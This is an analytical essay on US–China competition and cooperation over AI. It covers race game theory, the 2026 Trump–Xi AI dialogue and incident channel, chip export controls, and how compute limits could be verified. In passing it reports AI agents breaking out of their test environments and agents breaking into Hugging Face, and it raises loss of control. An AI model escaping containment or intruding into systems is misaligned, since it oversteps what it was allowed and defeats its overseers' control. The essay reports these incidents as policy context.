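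In a version where each firm would gladly stop if the other did, both race until disaster strikes if they trust each other too little. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or never. With high trust, two sensible firms will almost certainly stop. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm that expects to see quickly whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for proof before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops.

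### Is it really a race between states?

All of these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a country contains many players with games of their own, such as an American party that has to win the next presidential election. Abraham and colleagues note that races among states, companies and researchers overlap. Competition within a country weakens the argument from anarchy in one respect, because the American government has authority over OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two companies cut corners mainly because of each other, a national law could slow both without a treaty.

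Winning the race may also be worth less than the argument implies. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that the first country with AGI could dominate a rival that has nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% of the US population, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome such deterrence, an attacker would have to destroy almost every enemy weapon in one untested operation, or stop every warhead, including any that had been smuggled in. Even a brilliant new weapon design would have to go through factories and military bureaucracies before it was useful.

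Fearon's argument does not cover everything a government might fear. A country could lose much of its economic position without being invaded, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. But if he is right about military power, being second is much less terrible than those who argue from rivalry suppose, and the commitment problem is smaller too. Leaders' beliefs may still matter more than the facts. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a state could attack because it feared a decisive breakthrough, even if that breakthrough was technically impossible.

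A lead may not last, either. Abraham and colleagues point out that a country that is behind may benefit from the leader's work, and could even do better by coming second. The models mostly assume the value of a lead instead of estimating it. If leads are short, there is less to win, which should make restraint easier. But short leads also keep rivals close, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that can see each other's progress take the most risk when the race is close. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a brief lead is enough to do lasting harm to the other side.

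A state can also try to make itself less vulnerable to coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whoever wins the race, for instance by developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. This fits Jervis's view that states cooperate more easily when being cheated would not ruin them. The strategy would do much less about loss of control, since an AI system that nobody could stop might threaten every country wherever it was built.

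### Can talk of a race create one?

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) were concerned about the rhetoric of an AI race as well as the race itself. They warned that the rhetoric could encourage developers to neglect safety and could increase the risk of conflict. According to Jervis, a hunter in a stag hunt who says aloud that the others may desert makes them more likely to expect him to desert, and so more likely to desert themselves. An official who declares that China will never stop can have the same effect in Beijing, even if neither government wanted to race.

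Describing AI development as a race can also obscure the option of joint restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border. The memo compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It recommended that Britain build, without mentioning the possibility that neither would. Much advice on AI likewise compares only winning and losing.

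*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that people who favour racing usually treat the rival's speed as fixed, even though one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. The usual argument therefore leaves out a disadvantage of racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a premise of the case for racing is also a reason against it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then a race for it could provoke a war between great powers, besides raising the risk of losing control. They conclude that states which care most about survival face a "trust dilemma" and can escape it by cooperating.

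These arguments are persuasive only if the states are in a stag hunt, or close to one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government would race whatever the other said, and a state that dropped the rhetoric but kept building would have changed very little. Some of the rhetoric was also accurate, since companies and governments were investing heavily in AI, and leaders could hardly have hidden this from each other by describing it differently.

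### What evidence would tell the two games apart?

States' racing does not show which game they are in, because they would also race in a stag hunt if they did not trust each other. The behaviour of the state that is behind is even weaker evidence. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a form of restraint in which the follower races at full speed until it catches up, and only the leader holds back. A state that is racing to catch up may therefore still be willing to stop later.

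A state's behavior would be more informative when it has good reason to think its rival is holding back. It would slow down too if the situation were a stag hunt, but try to pull ahead if it were a prisoner's dilemma. A country with a comfortable lead is also a useful case, because it could slow down somewhat without being overtaken. If it believed the danger was serious and still kept going at full speed, it would probably be racing for the prize and not out of fear.

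The terms a government demands in negotiations would also help show whether it is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A state in a stag hunt mainly needs reassurance that its rival will comply, so a reliable way to check might be enough to bring it into an agreement. A state in a prisoner's dilemma would want to cheat even if it knew its rival was complying, so it would need to face a penalty larger than the gain from cheating. If governments rejected even limits that they could check, the stag hunt would look less likely, although they might only doubt that the checks would keep working.

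Changes in belief provide a further test. In the worked example, a government that raised its estimate of p from 5% to 15% should become willing to accept joint limits, provided its rival had done the same. If both governments believed the risk was high, knew this about each other, could check compliance and still refused limits, either relative gains or domestic interests would explain the refusal better than distrust. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers enter their own probability of doom, but outsiders have to guess what a president or a general secretary would enter.

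Public statements are weaker evidence. Jervis notes that a state that wants its rival to cooperate should play down what it would gain by cheating and stress how much it values joint restraint. A state that planned to cheat would say the same things. The company heads at the World Economic Forum may well have meant what they said, but they gave up nothing by saying it and did not commit any government. Private records of whether leaders prefer a lone lead to joint restraint would be stronger evidence, but historians usually have to wait decades to read them.

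## What have the United States and China been willing to accept?

The agreements a government joins or refuses are usually public, even though its private preferences may stay secret for decades. In 2024 the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's non-binding UN General Assembly resolution on AI. Their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva that May, and in November President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But the two governments held no second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office, and neither accepted a limit on its developers.

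### The American position

The Trump administration objects in principle to international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the summit's nonbinding declaration.

Trump took the same position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, telling delegates that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. According to Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026), he argued that whoever masters the technology first wins, and he refused to stifle something he said would be "bigger than the industrial revolution".

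Trump also claimed, wrongly, that the people warning about AI were "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. The 12-year figure goes back to a 2018 report by UN climate scientists on how fast emissions would have to fall to limit warming to 1.5°C, and they did not predict that everyone would die. Many of the people who warn about AI build it, including Altman and Amodei, who had recently called for more regulation and a slower pace. Narayanan and Kapoor make a fairer case against basing policy on forecasts of AI catastrophe.

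Trump has twice taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. A Chinese official negotiating an AI treaty with one American president would have to expect that the next one might leave it.

Trump told the delegates that "we have to be careful" and promised that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. He therefore accepts some national oversight, though the department can only enforce laws that Congress has passed. Earlier the same day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and said that the leading countries must share information about new dangers.

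### The Chinese position

Chinese leaders have publicly supported international governance of AI since at least October 2023, when Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. On 28 September 2026, a week after Trump's speech, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

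China has good reasons to prefer the UN. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, and many developing countries are more worried about being left without AI than about extinction. The Chinese proposals discuss these countries' concerns at length, including access to the technology and help in building expertise. None of the proposals limits how capable a model may become. China also risks little by offering UN oversight while the United States refuses it, because nobody will ask to send UN inspectors to a Chinese laboratory.

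China was quicker than the United States to impose binding rules on its own companies. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the Chinese public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitor AI risks and strengthen safety supervision. These measures show that the government can regulate its developers when it wants to. But much of the effort has gone into controlling chatbots' output, and the 2023 rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a system before release, there would be much the same gap in regulation as in Europe. A 2025 framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee discusses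 loss of control, but it is only guidance.

Xi told Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026 that their countries had both the capability and the responsibility to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Trump had earlier posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. The newspaper described the meeting as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

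Trump sounds much more cooperative in the official Chinese account of the meeting, carried by the party newspaper Global Times as *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), than he did at the UN. According to this account, he told Xi that AI bears on the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation. Xi asked both sides to use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", presumably a complaint about American chip controls.

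Almost nobody opposes human control, so Xi's phrase commits China to very little until someone defines it. Suppose an AI agent rewrites its developer's software all day and an engineer reads a summary in the evening. Negotiators would have to decide whether a human is in control, and whether the answer changes if the software is the agent's own training code.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

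The two governments held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term shortly before Xi's visit, at the eighth round of their trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and called it the first under the trade consultation mechanism. The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

At the summit Trump and Xi then agreed to make the dialogue a standing one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". Trump now calls all AI "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The dialogue is about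 AI in general, and its name does not mean that the two governments have taken up the scientists' call to prohibit superintelligence. China announced the same dialogue and channel in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), but kept the word "artificial".

Both governments have confirmed the September agreement in writing, which makes it their firmest agreement on AI since Trump returned to office, but it has almost no content. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought the summit was useful because it set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

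On 2 October the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian described what negotiators hoped to settle in November, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which cites a person involved in the talks on the Chinese side. According to the article, the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a severe loss of control. They would also need to decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it does not. China also wanted more countries to have a say.

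An agreement on those terms would have drawbacks for both governments. For example, American officials might have had to tell Beijing within days that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and to explain weaknesses in a leading American company's security while the company was still repairing them. Chinese officials would have to report their own laboratories' failures to a rival that restricts their access to chips. The agreement would still not limit frontier AI, but each government would learn something about the other's developers that was not public.

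Trade talks are an unusual place to negotiate AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads them for the United States, worked on the incident channel during the meetings before the summit, so AI safety at least had a senior official's backing and a forum that meets regularly. Negotiators can also exchange concessions on one subject for concessions on another. But a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could halt the AI talks too, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

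### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent said at a dinner in New York in November that AI would be a main subject when the two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen. According to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), the United States hoped to build a channel for the two governments to notify each other of risks and to exchange norms for testing large models.

The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. Afterwards Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said that he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety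 cooperation* (2026) also reported his warning that regulation could harm innovation.

The other reported result concerns military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Later in the interview he said, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The narrower version would allow a general to approve an offensive and leave a swarm of drones to choose every target in it, while the broader one would require a person to take part in each decision. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

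China's official accounts contain neither the guardrails nor the military understanding. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for more communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks" of AI and to keep it under human control. The fuller Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), also lists farm products, energy and "super intelligence", in that order, as areas where Trump wanted more cooperation. It ends with an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

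Bessent may still have been right despite the omission, because Chinese readouts are short and diplomats often leave out points that they have not yet cleared with their own military. But the reports of both understandings come from American television interviews, and the official Chinese accounts of the meeting contain no promise to keep AI systems from deciding to launch a major military operation.

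It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. On 11 November, *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported Bessent as saying that the United States had begun work on a new round, which could mean preparing or holding it. On 24 November, five days after the leaders had met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as "set for November". The Korea Times had suggested in September that the White House meant only the leaders' own meeting. If so, the exchange did happen, but in an hour that also had to cover trade and Taiwan.

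Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, they are likely to address tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. The report does not list AI among the topics for the meeting.

### Chip controls as an alternative to agreement

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

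The rule could slow Chinese developers down. Moonshot, one of them, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The United States still allows some chip sales to China, however. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell China its second-tier H200, and Bessent confirmed after Shenzhen that this was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence.

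Export controls appeal to a government that doubts treaties. The United States can impose them without China's consent and without accepting any limit on its own companies. It has to find smugglers and persuade other countries to help, but it does not have to trust Chinese promises about what happens inside a laboratory. American officials have been gathering that help. In mid-November the United States and nine other countries signed an agreement on AI supply chains, so the Trump administration is willing to make international agreements on AI when they strengthen its position. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (Zeng, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to closed and exclusive "small circles" when asked about the agreement.

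Chip controls, though, address only part of the dangers the scientists describe, because they slow the country that is behind without restricting the systems of the country that is ahead. The agents that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 belonged to American companies, which could buy chips freely.

A better argument for them is that a large lead gives the leader time to be careful, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A government that held China back could in principle use the time to test its own models properly. But Trump has rejected the idea of pacing development. Bessent treats the lead itself as a safety measure because he sees it as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He may be right about cyberattacks, but a lead does not protect against an American model that its developer cannot control.

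The controls also affect what China will agree to. Bessent said Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to build their own chips, and he thought they were probably many years behind. If they catch up, the United States will lose its most valuable leverage, so now may be the best time to offer to relax the controls in return for joint limits. Neither government has publicly suggested such an exchange. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but Chinese officials who read about guardrails and a new chip rule in the same week might understandably connect them.

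### Why have they accepted so little?

The American lead in AI cannot explain why the United States accepts less under Trump than it did under Biden. The lead is the simplest explanation for resistance to a limit, since the country that is ahead has the least reason to accept one, and it fits Trump's belief that the first to master AI wins. But the United States was also ahead in 2023 and 2024, when Biden's government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, made developers of the largest models report on their training and reached the nuclear understanding with Xi. None of that was a treaty, but it was much more than Trump offers.

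It isn't obvious that the country leading in AI should oppose limits, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader has a reason to slow down on its own. But that reason applies only if its government believes in the danger. Trump described the warnings as another false alarm, and a president who thinks so would presumably refuse limits even if the United States were in second place.

China's enthusiasm for rules probably serves its interests to some extent, but more by helping it catch up with the United States than by slowing the United States down. Chinese leaders ask for a UN forum in which they have many friends, an end to exclusive groups and fewer controls on technology. If they mainly wanted to slow the United States, they should have welcomed the calls for a slowdown that American company heads began to make in September 2026. China called this a "Cold War tactic" instead, and an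 equal slowdown would leave it in second place. China's domestic rules are also some evidence against the idea that it sees regulation only as a way to hold back foreigners, even if the party has its own reasons for wanting to control chatbots.

The remaining possibility is that both governments accept only measures that require no sacrifice, which fits most of the record. A dialogue takes up a few officials' time. The channel will impose no obligations until someone decides what must go through it, and the guardrails have no content. Even the military understanding requires little change from the United States, since a Pentagon directive of 2012 already required commanders to be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The understanding might become harder to keep to if weapons become so fast that waiting for a human means losing.

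Yet both governments do give something up for their AI policies. The United States forgoes chip sales to China, and China, if Bessent is right about the orders, is passing up better chips now to depend less on the United States later. Both will accept losses to weaken the other or become less dependent on it, but so far they have not done so for joint restraint. This looks more like concern about which side gains more than a general reluctance to accept losses.

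The incident channel is also barely two months old, and governments that distrust each other often start with something easy. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that quick results on farm trade could build trust for harder subjects, including AI and chips. The same reasoning could apply within AI, with a hotline first and limits later. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a shared duty would put a real burden on companies in both countries, and neither government has publicly proposed one to the other.

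## Could states check that others were keeping an agreement?

Suppose the United States and China agreed that developers must test every frontier model before releasing it. With no authority above them to check, each government would have to find out for itself whether the other's companies ran the tests. Arms control specialists call this verification. A government that can't do it reliably has to plan for the possibility that its rival is cheating.

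*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret violations only partly explains why so few arms treaties exist. A state could prove that it was keeping an agreement by letting its rival's inspectors go anywhere at any time. Inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race, so something else must stop states from allowing them in.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

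Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore requires inspections that catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

The requirements can conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a state that might cheat. A secret weapons programme would cost it 1, would have a 20% chance of success before the other side could react, and would be worth 40 if it succeeded. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7. If the programme succeeded, the state would lose the deal, because the new weapon would soon become obvious. It would also lose the deal if the programme failed and inspectors caught it. If inspectors catch a failed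 attempt with probability t, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8t). This matches or exceeds the expected gain only if t is at least 62.5%.

Suppose inspections thorough enough to push t above 75% would reveal too many military secrets. A deal is still possible with t between 62.5% and 75%. But if the secret programme had a 25% chance of success instead of 20%, t would have to reach about 87%, and no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspectors learned nothing except whether a state was complying.

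Iraq is their starkest case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons, and the office that concealed the programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons to hide.

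Other governments avoided the problem by choosing what to limit. Between the world wars, the naval powers capped their battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. They did not cap aircraft or armies, partly because doing so would have required inspectors, and British leaders feared inspectors would discover how low their military stocks had fallen. In the 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept the same inspections at home. The two sides eventually agreed on much narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the others.

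Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This suggests that the trade-off between transparency and security is common, but not that it was decisive in every case.

### Why AI is a difficult technology to inspect

Almost every weapon shares some technology with civilian life. The trade-off is more severe when outsiders find it hard to tell military uses of that technology from civilian ones, because inspectors then have to look more closely. It is also more severe when armies and businesses use the technology everywhere, because close inspection then reveals many things that have nothing to do with the agreement.

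| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: states agreed limits and could watch from satellites | Warships and combat aircraft: states agreed some limits, with little or no inspection |
| Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since about 1970: states agreed almost no limits |

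The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites. They failed partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The Soviet Union, for example, wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Inspectors could have helped settle such disputes, but by then satellites had so many military and commercial uses that the Reagan administration thought inspections might reveal too much.

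Both features make an agreement on AI hard to check. An army and a business can use the same general-purpose model, and outsiders cannot see what either is doing with it. Hospitals, banks and armies are all building these models into their work, so an inspector with full access to a model could learn both trade secrets and military plans. The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen has the same weakness, because a drone whose operator approves each target looks exactly like one that chooses its own.

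Governments could instead react to harmful acts, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, which they would notice without inspectors. But they would be reacting after the damage was done, which is too late if it is irreversible.

A limit on all large training runs would be easier to check than a ban on military AI, because inspectors would not have to separate military from civilian work. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and that spies could then have spotted violations easily. But such a ban would also have meant giving up lorries and tractors. A limit on training would likewise sacrifice more of what people want from the technology than a ban on military AI would.

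### Counting chips

Most proposals of this kind limit compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. People can copy software in seconds, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft treaty to limit compute, and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

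The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published its own draft agreement in November 2025, titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the draft's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Runs below 10²² would need no permission.

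Developers with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would also have to bring their chips to declared sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold easily, but crossing the upper one would be impractical.

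Each country would have 120 days to give an international technical body a register of its larger clusters, with their locations, chip counts and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until the technical body had certified that it had been destroyed. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them.

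However, a register of chips is also a list of targets. The draft states that chips in declared sites would be easier to disable if a country broke the agreement. It also suggests using chips that a council led by the United States and China could switch off remotely. A government whose hospitals and armed forces depended on those chips might well see this as a security threat, even if it did not intend to cheat.

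### What outsiders can already see

*Huawei Horinger* (2026), a profile of a data centre in Inner Mongolia by the research group Epoch AI, shows how much people can learn about a site without an inspector. As of November 2026, the group estimated that the data centre had as much computing power as 81,000 H100 chips and supplied its computers with 170 megawatts.

The analysts first used satellite images to follow the construction of each building, starting with land clearance in October 2023. Coloured smears over the cooling towers showed that the fans were turning, and cars outside one building were another sign that it had opened. They then used the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers needed. Their count of chips is less direct, because it depends on which Huawei chips they think are inside and on a report that about 76% of the racks in the wider district are in use.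 If every rack at the site were full, the site would have about a third more computing power than they estimate.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Outsiders can therefore compare the largest sites in China and the United States, but satellite images don't show what the chips are doing. By Epoch AI's figures, the Horinger site could reach MIRI's 10²⁴ limit in about three and a half hours, even at half its theoretical speed, and then return to serving customers.

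Smaller sites are harder to find. The MIRI draft suggests that a country could hardly hide a data centre with 100,000 H100s and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and below 100 it may become quite difficult. A limit of 16 H100s is far below what other countries can detect from outside. They would have to rely on the host government to find most of the small clusters, even though its honesty is in question.

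Even the total for a whole country is uncertain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. These estimates include data centres that do no AI work, and intelligence agencies presumably know more than market analysts. But the largest Chinese data centre tenant files no American-style annual report, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to be harder when one rival is much more closed than the other. China can learn a lot about American data centres from company filings and local newspapers, while the United States would need inspections to learn as much about China's.

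Records from chip makers may also become less useful. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese factories produce more. Inspectors who relied on the records of Nvidia and TSMC would then miss more of the world's supply of AI chips, unless China opened its factories to them.

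### Checking how people use the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that states could combine. It considers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. A country would have to show that its declared work was what it claimed, and that it was doing no other such work at known or hidden sites. Inspectors need good ways to verify each of these, because a country that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check.

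| Method | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | Some versions are common, but need research to withstand a hostile state | Each side has to trust the chip's suppliers |
| Taps on network cables | Devices compare the data that chips exchange with the declared work | Needs research | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
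| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare total activity with the declared work | Needs research | Small runs may fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Could start soon | People may lie well |
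| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Other countries find it hard to check the findings |

The method that uses power meters resembles a financial audit. A company declares that it spent three months training a model, and keeps its code, its data and copies of the model from different stages. Inspectors choose a few segments of the training and repeat them on a small set of computers that both sides have secured. If the results match, the company probably did the work it declared. The meters show how heavily the company used all its chips during those months. If the declared work accounts for all of that use, the company had no spare capacity for a large secret run.

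Inspectors could do all this without taking the model away or seeing how it worked. Like the sensor at the missile factory, such equipment could ease the trade-off between transparency and security by revealing little besides whether a country was complying. But it would have to withstand governments' attempts to fool it or use it for spying. Baker and colleagues think that until researchers make substantial progress, a cheating country could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors.

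The MIRI draft's rough timetable for the chip features relies on a 2024 estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop versions able to withstand a capable state that feared being caught. Weaker versions might take only months. The draft kept this estimate in late 2025 because there had been no known significant progress since. Replacing old chips with new ones might then take about four years, while modifying existing chips that inspectors had already located might take one to two. Development and rollout together might therefore take three to nine years.

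Until then, the draft would rely on inspectors and cameras inside data centres, and would require operators to switch off any chips that nobody could check. One simple measure is to connect chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so slow connections would let companies keep running models for customers but prevent them from training large ones.

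People who work in the industry may be the best source of information until the equipment is ready. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a large secret project would probably involve someone foreign agencies or inspectors could reach. A treaty could require governments to protect whistleblowers. But a Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret state project would risk prosecution as a spy, as would an American working on a classified one.

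Whistleblowers might matter more than any count of chips for checking the incident reports that the United States and China have been discussing, because a satellite image can't show that an AI agent has escaped from its test environment.

### The hardest cases

A fixed limit on compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations with one that takes 10²², and would no longer have to report it. Sixteen H100s could train it in a week instead of two years. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided roughly two years' worth of these savings on its own.

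The draft would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. Such research is much harder to check than chips, because a researcher can work out a new idea on paper. The draft also relies on an assumption made in 2025 that people could not do much to advance superintelligence by running existing models, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That is harder to believe after the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. If existing models can help design their successors, inspectors would also have to check what people were using them for.

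Developers could also spread a training run over many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, together costing about $50 million at 2025 prices, could perform 10²⁴ operations in roughly a week if exchanging data took no time, and each cluster would be too small to require registration by itself. Ordinary internet connections are slow, so the run would take longer in practice. The draft would treat chips as one cluster if they had a fast connection or worked on the same task, but inspectors would still have to notice that they were working together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists advances in this kind of distributed training among the core difficulties for verification.

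Models that anyone can download pose a different problem, because nobody can recall the copies. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. Chinese developers have released more since, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. The draft would let people keep using older models but ban further training of them above 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s could reach that level in about ten weeks without appearing on the register.

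Each government would probably worry most about secret state programmes. A government could make its companies declare every chip and still hide some of its own. The draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that matter for national security, and rely more on automatic checks there. This would protect military secrets, but it would also make those sites the obvious place to hide a forbidden project. According to the draft, large secret AI facilities run by states probably did not exist yet in 2025, but they might if governments came to see superintelligence as a source of power.

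### Is political will what is missing?

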